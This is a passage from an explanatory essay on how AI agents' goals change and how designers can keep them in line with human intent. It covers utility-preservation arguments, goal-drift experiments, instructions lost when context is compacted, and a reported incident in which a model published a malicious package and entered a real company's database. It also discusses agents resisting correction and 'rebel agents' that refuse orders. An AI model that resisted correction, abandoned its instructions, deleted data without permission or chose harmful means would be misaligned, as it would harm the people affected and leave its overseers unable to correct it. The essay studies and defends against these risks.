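The distinction is hard to apply because nobody has written down *A* in full. If they had, the agent could optimise it directly. In another task, SAGA designed chemical plants that separate a mixture into pure products. It began with purity as its only objective and later added others, including equipment cost. Costs improved, and purity varied slightly because the objectives partly conflicted. An engineer would probably welcome that trade. But if the planner kept increasing the weight on cost, it would at some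 point be designing for low cost instead of purity, and the written goal does not specify where that point is.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

An observer can start with a measure the agent does not see. Du and colleagues hid their evaluation measures from SAGA during each run. If the agent's own score rises while the hidden one falls, as accuracy did in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, then the agent's proxy has failed. The agent may have adopted a bad proxy by mistake, so this does not show that its aim has changed. The hidden measure may also be wrong. SAGA's hidden measures for antibiotics were computer predictions, so laboratory results are better evidence.

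A laboratory test can also support a revision. In a task to design small proteins that attach to a cancer-related target, researchers tested 24 designs and three attached. The combined score that SAGA had developed separated these three from the rest better than chance would explain, and none of the standard scores did so alone. Three successes is a small sample, but this is the right kind of evidence because it compares the new proxy with the result people wanted.

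SAGA saves every set of objectives, the analyser's reports and the code for each score, so an observer can check whether each change responded to a real fault in the candidates. The observer can also rescore old candidates with the new objectives to see which ones gain. If a revision mainly raises the scores of candidates that violate the written goal, the agent's explanation for it deserves little weight, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any change.

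The most direct test is to show the agent that its proxy has failed. Suppose the research team tells the survey robot that it has been counting the same shoal repeatedly. If the robot still wants to find the healthiest part of the reef, it should look for a better measure. If it accepts that the count is misleading but keeps maximising it, the count has probably become an end in itself. The team would need to repeat the test in different forms, because the robot might have misunderstood, and a capable agent might recognise the test and behave as its observers hoped.

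The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. Zhang and colleagues fixed the stages of the work and limited what each agent could change. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, agents selected favourable results and modified the programs that evaluated them.

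## How an agent's goals can change against its designers' intent

An agent that can rewrite its measures of success may also be able to rewrite its final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes a well-known argument that a capable agent would choose not to. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including a tendency to protect their utility functions from modification.

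The argument assumes that an agent chooses by predicting what each available action will lead to and judging the results by its current goals. Changing its goal is one of those actions. Suppose the survey robot wants a complete map but could change its goal to having a full battery. It predicts that it would then stay at the charger and leave the map unfinished. That result is bad by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. It gives no weight to the satisfaction it would later get from a full battery.

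Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but they differ from the drives of a rover like MADbot because nobody builds them in. An agent would protect almost any goal for the same reason. This helps designers who gave the agent the right goal, but if they made a mistake, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions, though he discusses a few that would have reason to change them.

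### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and selects the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates an agent's ability to modify itself by allowing any change at any time.

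Suppose a delivery robot scores one point per parcel and can deliver eight parcels a day. One night it discovers that it can rewrite its goal so that a day of idling scores 10. Let *u* be its present scoring and *u*′ the new one. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy it would follow after the rewrite, which is to idle. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the rewrite as follows:

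- hedonistic: *u*′(idling) = 10
- ignorant: *u*(what π would do) = 8
- realistic: *u*(what π′ would do) = 0

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites the goal and idles |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps delivering |

The *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have by then, so an easier goal looks like an improvement. The *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal but fails to predict that the rewrite will change its behaviour. It expects to deliver eight parcels either way, so it has no reason to avoid the rewrite, even though it would deliver none afterwards. The *realistic* agent judges by its present goal and predicts its later behaviour correctly. Omohundro's argument applies only to the realistic agent.

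Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than giving itself the highest possible score for everything. If that score is 1 per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most that any agent could earn. An ignorant agent places the same value on its future whichever modification it makes, so it may damage itself at any time.

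The proof for a realistic agent works by contradiction. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that, after some observation it considers possible, would act worse than its current policy, as judged by its current scoring. Adopting that policy would lower the agent's expected score, so an agent that chooses optimally would not do it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a weaker version, for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

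The result concerns only changes the agent itself makes to its policy or utility function. A realistic chess-playing agent would not redefine its goal so that every position counts as a win, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. The theorem also does not cover ordinary learning. An agent that adjusts its behaviour with experience is still following one policy in this model, because a policy can depend on the agent's whole history.

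Realistic agents also have drawbacks. If designers gave the delivery robot the wrong goal and tried to replace that goal, the robot would expect the change to lower its score under the current goal, so it would resist. If the utility function is supposed to improve as the agent learns what people want, the agent would prefer to stop learning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's procedure for revising a proxy assumes that the agent will not interfere with the revisions, but a realistic agent would have a reason to.

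### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent's goal may lose its clear meaning even if the agent tries to keep it. An agent describes its surroundings with a model, or *ontology*, which determines what kinds of thing it can represent. De Blanc points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that designers may define a goal in terms of the states or objects in that model. If the agent then replaces its model with a better one, the old goal may be undefined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

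For example, suppose the survey robot's first model divides everything it meets into water and seabed. Its goal is to map the seabed. It later learns a better model, which distinguishes solid rock from a layer of soft mud lying on top, and the word "seabed" does not appear in it. To keep using its old utility function *U*, the robot needs a translation φ from states in the new model to states in the old one:

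*U*′(*s*) = *U*(φ(*s*))

If φ translates "seabed" as the top of the mud, the robot may have finished its map. If φ translates it as the rock, the robot may have to remap the muddy areas. Both translations agree with the old model where the rock is bare. Wanting to preserve its goal does not help the robot, because it has to decide which of the two new goals counts as the old one. Designers who wanted the map for laying a cable might choose differently from those who wanted to know where a ship could anchor.

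de Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises. The problem is especially relevant to agents that learn their goal spaces from experience, because their descriptions of the world change as they learn.

### What these arguments assume

Omohundro's argument, the three value functions and de Blanc's crises all concern an agent with a coherent utility function. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function is also explicit. The agent can identify it, predict the effect of changing it and replace it without changing anything else. A language model that receives its goal in a sentence has no separate utility function of this kind.

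Critics have disputed the assumption as part of an argument about *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Against Instrumental Convergence* accepts that simple utility maximisers would behave this way but argues that most possible minds are not utility maximisers in the usual sense.

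Every agent's behaviour fits some utility function. As Everitt and colleagues note, any policy is optimal for the function that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent does what that policy recommends. A robot that mapped for a week and then sat at its charger for a month would be maximising such a function the whole time. But nobody could use the function to predict that the robot would protect its goal, because the function only restates what the robot does.

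Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why agents might become more coherent. An agent with incoherent preferences has an incentive to reform them, and the people or selection processes that produce it may also push it towards coherence. For example, suppose a robot prefers mapping to charging, charging to surfacing and surfacing to mapping. It might use up its battery switching between them, so both the robot and its designers would gain if it stopped. This suggests some pressure towards coherence, but does not establish how coherent any particular agent has become.

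A more recent objection applies even to coherent agents. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Means-end rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it is not irrational for failing to pursue it.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She paints all day and does not press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she does not paint. In their view, Marian is never irrational, because she works towards the goal for as long as she has it.

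One critic, in an online discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is a necessary means of getting one. Another participant compares two things that an agent might maximise:

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + … or *V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + …

A realistic agent judges every future state *s* by its present values *V*₀, so it protects them. A hedonistic agent judges each state by the values it will have at the time, so it would like to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. The same participant adds that people have so far failed to find a satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

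The reply is convincing for an agent that plans ahead, since Marian's goal on the first day is for the wall to be blue on the second. Southan says in the discussion that the paper's target is narrow. He finds it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for other reasons, for example because developers build them that way. Everyone in the dispute can therefore accept that goal preservation depends on how an agent evaluates the future. Developers would have to find out how the agents they build evaluate it.

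### Goals that training gets wrong

An agent can also acquire the wrong goal without considering a change. In *goal misgeneralization*, designers reward the right thing in training, but in a new situation the agent keeps its skills and uses them to pursue a goal the designers didn't intend.

The standard early example comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though it was still good at avoiding obstacles.

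The reward function was correct, because the agent earned points only for the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so either goal would have earned the same reward. The agent's goal probably already differed from the designers' during training, but the difference only showed when the new levels moved the coin.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward function contains no mistake. With an incomplete proxy, such as a reward function that leaves out the reef, designers could in principle notice the omission by reading it. Suppose the survey robot trained only in places with a red buoy at the launch point. It might learn to return to red buoys, and nobody would find out until a mission passed a red buoy that belonged to somebody else. If the robot were also a realistic agent, it would then protect the goal it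 had learned, because it would judge any correction by that wrong goal.

### Drift in a trading simulation

Agents built on language models usually get their goal from a *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the text they work from. That text, called the *context*, grows as the agent acts and receives replies. Researchers have tested whether agents keep to their original goal as the context grows.

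Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had an agent manage investments at a fictional firm. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months of trading. Shares that suited one goal did not suit the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing. News articles and emails pressured the agent to favour the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

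The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on suitable companies without pressure − share spent with pressure

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on suitable companies when it is not under pressure and 60% when it is, its drift is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers ran each test 20 times on each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

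With a prompt that only stated the goal, drift over 30 steps ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to maximise profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other consideration completely, greatly reduced drift in every model. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the first prompt, since a human fund manager told to maximise profit might also pay some attention to an email about polluted groundwater.

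Another test checked whether a subgoal could replace the final goal, the process Sloman described. The final goal was to minimise emissions, but the agent's instructions were to maximise profit until the firm reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the firm had reached this size, return to its final goal and sell its high-emission shares. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

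Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it kept only a few shares that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps. In runs that combined the profit phase with pressure, the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, and GPT-4o mini usually gave one that matched the subgoal. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

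Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so length alone was not the main cause. They also kept the messages to the agent but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random text. Agents did worse later when there was more of this text, which suggests that they tend to continue whatever pattern their context contains. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

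If this explanation is right, the agent keeps buying profitable shares because its context is full of such purchases from the previous 32 steps, not because it has considered a new goal and decided to adopt it. This kind of drift would then have little to do with Omohundro's argument.

### Whether newer models hold their goals better

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated these tests on more recent models. Their score depends on what the agent holds at the time, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

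drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*

*A* is the amount in shares that suit the assigned goal, *M* the amount in shares that do not, and *T* the total budget. An agent with 75% of its budget in suitable shares and 25% in unsuitable ones has a drift of 0.25.

Under the original kind of pressure, all the newer models showed almost no drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. The system prompt still gave the original goal, but the context contained a long record of that agent ignoring it.

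| Test with a goal of maximising profit | Models that consistently kept or returned to it |
|---|---|
| Pressure for 30 steps | All the newer models |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Taking over after a 16-step subgoal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Taking over after a 32-step subgoal | GPT-5.1 |

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further after taking over. Other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, seemed to recognise the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively. After the longer subgoal, for example, most models bought the right shares with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget, including shares they already held, though carelessness could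 equally explain it.

Inheritance matters because developers often divide long tasks between several agents, or restart an agent with notes from its predecessor. One of the island agents kept a mistaken belief about climbing in its files, and notes could pass on a mistaken goal in the same way.

A short test of whether a model follows its system prompt over later messages does not reliably show how well it will resist drift in a long run. Menon and colleagues ran such a test by having a user directly contradict the prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the prompt every time, and Qwen3-235B came next. Yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift, while the Gemini models usually obeyed the user but did better in several drift tests.

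The researchers also had agents sort the queue in a hospital emergency department. Most models recovered from inherited drift there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most people would probably want an agent to drift here. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its prompt, so it is a useful guide to whether the agent has departed from its designers' intent only if the prompt expresses that intent well.

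### Drift in coding agents

The same difficulty affects the evidence from programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had agents complete 12 tasks in a row on a small software project. Standing instructions required the agent to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments favouring the opposite, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about a legal investigation. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs of each experiment.

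GPT-5 mini gradually stopped following instructions to skip a repeated security check to save time when the comments argued for keeping the check. It followed the instructions in every run at the start, but by the ninth task it violated them in every run. In the same experiment, Haiku 4.5 never violated the instructions, and Grok Code Fast 1 violated them in only one run.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that protected them. For example, both often began to remove personal details from data even though their instructions told them not to. The comments affected GPT-5 mini most here. It never removed the details without the comments, but did so almost every time with them. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse and stopped protecting privacy after reading that the protection made the data less useful.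 It openly described exporting records "without anonymization" in its messages to the user.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour could be reasonable if the comments were true, since few companies want insecure payment software. But the agent could not check them, and anyone able to edit the code could have written them. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a security concern to make an agent ignore legitimate instructions. The evidence is limited to small projects, three pairs of values and instructions that forced a choice between two options.

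*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an agent given a broad task has to adapt its subgoals, but that testers have no agreed criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. For example, an agent might change its priorities in response to new intelligence, which is acceptable, or because it is optimising for a misreading of the commander's intent, which is not. An observer who sees only the change in behaviour may not know which has happened.

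### Instructions that get lost

Agents can depart from their instructions even when nothing in the context gives them a reason to. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on a software debugging task with eight rules, three requiring the agent to include something in its answers and five prohibiting something. As the conversation grew longer, the agents kept following the requirements but increasingly broke the prohibitions. This makes an agent harder to monitor, because the rules it still follows are the ones whose effects are easy to see.

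A restriction can also disappear from the context. When a conversation gets too long, many systems replace it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the system compacted the agent's context when it exceeded 100,000 tokens.

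| Stage | Sessions in which the agent deleted emails without permission |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the restriction repeated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had left out the restriction. The agent still had the goal of tidying the inbox, but it had lost the condition that made the goal acceptable. Repeating the restriction more than halved the failures but did not eliminate them, so the omission was not the only cause.

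Newer agents can also fail at long tasks by stopping too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items, and used a separate program to count them. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items. With 100 items, each succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition. Stopping too soon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's goal has changed, since the agent may have lost count.

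Newer models are clearly better at resisting arguments for a different goal, at least in the trading simulation. There is less evidence that they do better when the context misleads them by including another agent's mistakes or omitting an important restriction. Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Harm without a change of goal

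Some of the most serious recent incidents involved agents whose goals had not changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, on a fictional network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope for the exercise.

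Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a number by using credentials for online payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

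Every step was a subgoal of obtaining the flag. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents. It instead faulted them for recklessness, because they were willing to keep trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm, and for biased reasoning, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

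Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When the researchers reran it from points in the original record and made this evidence clearer, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, although it usually continued in reruns.

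These findings rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal everything that influences them. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems.

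A separate case comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations.

A developer watching only for changes of goal would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model was doing what the prompt asked. The model was self-motivated only in the first degree, since people had supplied its final goal. The incidents are therefore evidence about how an agent chooses its means, and they do not support claims that current models have replaced their assigned goals with their own.

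### Kinds of goal change

None of the experiments described here recorded a goal change in ordinary use. The last row of the table gives Anthropic's incidents for comparison.

| What happens | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adopts an easier goal | It judges the future by the goal it will have then | Argued, with a proof for idealised agents |
| The agent damages its own goal | It does not predict how the change will affect its behaviour | Argued, with a proof for idealised agents |
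| The goal loses its meaning | The agent replaces its model of the world | Argued |
| The agent pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal | Training situations did not distinguish the two | Shown in tests |
| A subgoal replaces the final goal | Possibly, the agent continues a pattern in its context | Shown in tests |
| The agent gives in to a competing goal | Messages or comments appeal to other values | Shown in tests |
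| The agent adopts another agent's drift | It takes over a record of past mistakes | Shown in tests |
| The agent ignores a restriction | The context grows long, or a summary omits the restriction | Shown in tests |
| The agent keeps its goal but uses harmful means | Recklessness and biased reasoning | Seen on real systems during security tests |

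## Keeping self-chosen goals within human intent

In 2018, Aha called goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", but he did not have a method for constraining it. He wanted guarantees that an agent's changes of goal would match its operator's intent, whether or not the operator was supervising. Such guarantees are hard to give if the agent meets situations that nobody predicted, and harder still if it keeps learning new models of its surroundings.

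Designers can limit the goals an agent is able to generate, the goals it adopts, and the actions it takes to achieve them. Suppose the survey robot comes across a shipwreck. Its designers could have kept it from forming goals about anything except the seabed, required approval before it adopted the goal of exploring the wreck, or let it explore the wreck but prohibited it from touching anything.

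### Steering which goals a robot generates

A robot that learns out of curiosity may spend its time on skills nobody needs. In a home, it might also search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes directing this curiosity with a *purpose*, which is what the designers or users want from the robot. The framework has three levels, shown here for a household robot.

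| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the user wants | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| Desire | The robot's internal version of the purpose, which applies in any home | The same condition, in terms the robot can evaluate |
| State-goal | A particular state of a particular home | Bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case |

Some desires are *needs*, which a designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged. These resemble the drives of a rover like MADbot. Other desires are *missions*, which the robot learns from its user.

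The robot uses its desires to generate goals. In simplified notation, its goal in a given home is the set of observations

*G* = {*o* : *f*(*o*) ∈ *D*}

where *o* is something the robot might observe, *f* translates it into the abstract terms of the desire, and *D* is the set of conditions that satisfy the desire. A camera image of apples in a pot and pears on a plate would belong to *G*, although nobody had listed that arrangement in advance. Some members of *G* can be worth more than others. If the purpose is to have apples in a basket on the table, for example, the value might rise with the number of apples and fall as the basket gets further from the table.

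The framework leaves designers with several problems, and three matter most here. One is the *alignment problem*, which is to make the robot's desire match the user's purpose. The two match if they correspond to the same physical states in every home, even though the user and the robot perceive those states differently. A designer could build in a desire to keep the battery charged, but this approach doesn't work for wishes that vary from user to user. The user could show the robot examples, but if these are red apples in one bowl and yellow pears in another, the robot might learn to sort by colour rather than by type of fruit. The user could also state the purpose in ordinary language, so that the purpose and the mission are the same sentence. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that language is ambiguous, so the user and the robot may still interpret the sentence differently.

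Users may also expect different amounts of skill. If *R*(*s*) measures how reliably the robot can bring about state *s*, and *S* contains every state that fulfils the purpose, a user might require either of these:

*R*(*s*) > threshold for at least one *s* in *S*

*R*(*s*) > threshold for every *s* in *S*

If a user just wants a tidy kitchen, a robot needs to learn only one good arrangement, but if the user plans to ask for particular arrangements later, the robot needs to practise them all. If it prepares for the wrong requirement, it will either waste time or lack skills it needs, even though it has understood the purpose.

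The *grounding problem* is working out what a desire means in a particular home. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a vision program could identify the fruit and the containers, and the robot could then imagine an arrangement that satisfies the desire. If it sees two apples, two pears and two containers, it might imagine the apples in one and the pears in the other. But a handbag is also a container, so the robot needs to know more than the purpose specifies.

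The *arbitration problem* is to choose between desires. One solution is a strict hierarchy, in which the robot has to satisfy its more important desires before it attends to the others. Another is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each desire's current priority. Baldassarre and colleagues mention the *softmax* rule, which in its simplest form is

*pᵢ* = exp(*qᵢ*) / Σ exp(*qⱼ*)

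where *qᵢ* is the priority of desire *i*. If avoiding damage has a priority of 3 and cleaning has a priority of 1, the robot will attend to avoiding damage about 88% of the time and to cleaning the other 12%. This is a reasonable way to divide time between cleaning and recharging, but a safety rule should not lose one time in eight. A strict hierarchy avoids that, although a robot that had to be perfectly safe before doing anything else might never move.

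Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a user who adjusts these priorities by trial and error. The robot needs energy and company, and it satisfies its need for company by finding a person who smiles at it. The user gives it the mission of visiting people during the day, worth 1 point per visit. The robot also visits at night, when people are asleep, because it loses nothing by doing so. The user therefore adds a reward of up to 1 point for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 points for visiting at night. A robot that both recharged and visited at night would score −10 + 1 = −9 on its mission, so it now has a strong reason not to visit then.

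The user's correction would also give the agent a reason to stay away if someone fell at night and called for help. The user corrected the behaviour that had come up but did not think of this exception, so the original specification problem returns on a smaller scale.

A purpose can also direct what the robot explores, for example by pointing its camera at fruit and containers. This would reduce practice on useless objects, like the shovel in the Minecraft experiments. But it could also remove useful intermediate steps. For example, practicing with the idle joystick led Forestier and colleagues' robot to a working one.

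### Deciding which goals an agent may adopt

A goal can fit an agent's general purpose and still be wrong for a particular mission. In Aha's account, an agent that cannot reach its operator may consider other objectives only within the limits of *operator intent*, meaning what the operator was trying to achieve. If *I*(*s*) is the set of goals that the operator would accept in state *s*, the agent may adopt a new goal *g*′ only if

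*g*′ ∈ *I*(*s*)

This is easier to specify than a complete goal function, because designers only have to exclude bad goals, not identify the best one. For the survey robot, *I*(*s*) might always include surfacing and waiting, and never include leaving the survey area. Aha also suggests that an agent with an unachievable goal could look for a more specific version that would still satisfy the operator.

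*I*(*s*) still depends on the state, and a team that never thought about divers has not decided whether freeing one from a net is within its intent. If the team defines its intent narrowly, the robot may not attempt the rescue, but a definition broad enough to cover unforeseen rescues may also cover goals the team would have rejected.

An agent can ask its operator instead of guessing. The tactical battle manager, a program that flies uncrewed aircraft alongside a human pilot, does not ask before changing its goal, but the pilot can overrule it. Fighter pilots tested the program in a simulator, each leading a team with one to three of these aircraft. They reported that it reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. Requiring them to approve every change in advance would have given them more control but also more work.

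Approval costs much more when the operator is out of reach. The survey robot has to surface before it can ask a question, so it needs to decide when a question is worth the trip. Let *p* be the chance that the team would reject the new goal, *L* the loss from pursuing a goal the team would reject, and *c* the cost of asking. On average, asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose making the trip would leave two square kilometres unmapped, and pursuing a goal the team would reject could lead to the loss of the vehicle. If each square kilometre is worth one point and the vehicle is worth 100, the robot should ask whenever *p* is above 2%. But it has to estimate *p* itself. It is most likely to underestimate *p* when it has misunderstood what the team wants, which is also when it most needs to ask. And if a diver is running out of air, the answer may arrive too late.

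The team could approve some kinds of goal in advance, such as any goal that brings the robot closer to the launch point, so that the robot would surface and wait for approval only for other goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) develops a theory of advance approval for personal assistants. The assistant acts under a *mandate*, a standing authorisation that the person it serves can revoke. Within that mandate, it decides whether to act, ask, keep monitoring, wait or deliberately do nothing.

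In one of Dias Ferreira's examples, an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It should raise the warning first, hold the health alert until there is a pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first. A mandate to help with work, family and health would permit any of these orderings, so the user still depends on the assistant's judgment.

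Dias Ferreira also separates the power to revoke a mandate from the power to shut an agent down. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for someone, but the agent may keep running. Every agent should therefore have an identifiable owner who can stop it. Neither power helps while a robot is underwater and out of contact, but a research team could give it a mandate that expires unless they renew it.

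Approval is useful only if the operator understands the request. Aha reports research in which an interface that displayed an agent's models and reasoning improved operators' awareness of the situation and increased their trust. But if the agent doesn't deserve that trust, a clear display might just make operators quicker to approve a bad goal.

### Restricting the actions that serve a goal

Limits on goals would not have prevented the attack on PyPI, because the model was pursuing the goal its testers had assigned. Preventing that kind of harm requires limits on actions. Aha's group built such limits into its disaster-relief system, which coordinates a team of vehicles from a central program.

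The operator sends the program commands and constraints. The program selects a goal, makes a plan and a schedule, and assigns a command to each vehicle. Each vehicle then follows a *finite state automaton*, a controller with a fixed set of modes, such as "survey" or "return to base", and rules for switching between them when the vehicle's sensors detect something.

Writing these controllers by hand is tedious and leads to mistakes. In this system, another program constructs them from a specification in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, a specification might include the requirement

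always (fuel is low → next, return to base)

A specification of the type Aha's group used has the general form

assumptions about the surroundings → requirements on the vehicle

The program treats the task as a game against an opponent that controls everything the vehicle does not. It searches for a controller that meets the requirements whatever the opponent does, as long as the assumptions hold. The resulting guarantee is much stronger than a test result because it covers every sequence of events that the assumptions allow. The method can also expose conflicts before launch, because if two requirements can clash, as the naval agent's rules about storms and rescues did, the program will find that no controller satisfies both.

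The vehicles also monitor their own condition. A vehicle checks that it has enough fuel to reach a location before setting off. If a problem develops on the way, the vehicle returns to base to refuel or, if it is an aircraft, may land.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers how a vehicle carries out a command, but not whether the central program chose the right goal. If the program sends a vehicle to the wrong building, the vehicle will survey the wrong building correctly.
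- It depends on the assumptions. If the specification assumes that the base is always clear for landing, the guarantee may no longer hold once debris covers the base.
- It depends on the sensors, since a controller cannot respond to low fuel if the gauge shows a full tank.
- It covers only what the designers wrote down. If they require an aircraft to land when its fuel runs low but forget to protect the roads, it may land in front of an ambulance without violating the specification.

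The last gap is the most serious for an agent that may meet situations nobody foresaw. Designers can use this method more reliably for limits defined by what a vehicle measures, such as "stay inside the survey area", than for limits such as "do not disturb the reef".

Computation also sets a limit, because the work of constructing a controller grows with the square of the number of goals. Ten times as many goals would take about 100 times as much work. Aha considers this impractical for large teams of robots. His group's system keeps each specification short by assigning tasks to vehicles before it constructs the controllers.

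### Agents that refuse orders

All of these limits treat the operator's wishes as the standard, but operators make mistakes too. Aha and his colleague Alexandra Coman have proposed *rebel agents*, which can object to a command or even reject it while the operator is available. According to Aha, such an agent might rebel because:

- it has information the operator lacks, which indicates that the current action, plan or goal will fail
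- it recognises that the operator or someone else is in danger
- it faces an ethical dilemma
- it gives another objective a higher priority for reasons of social justice

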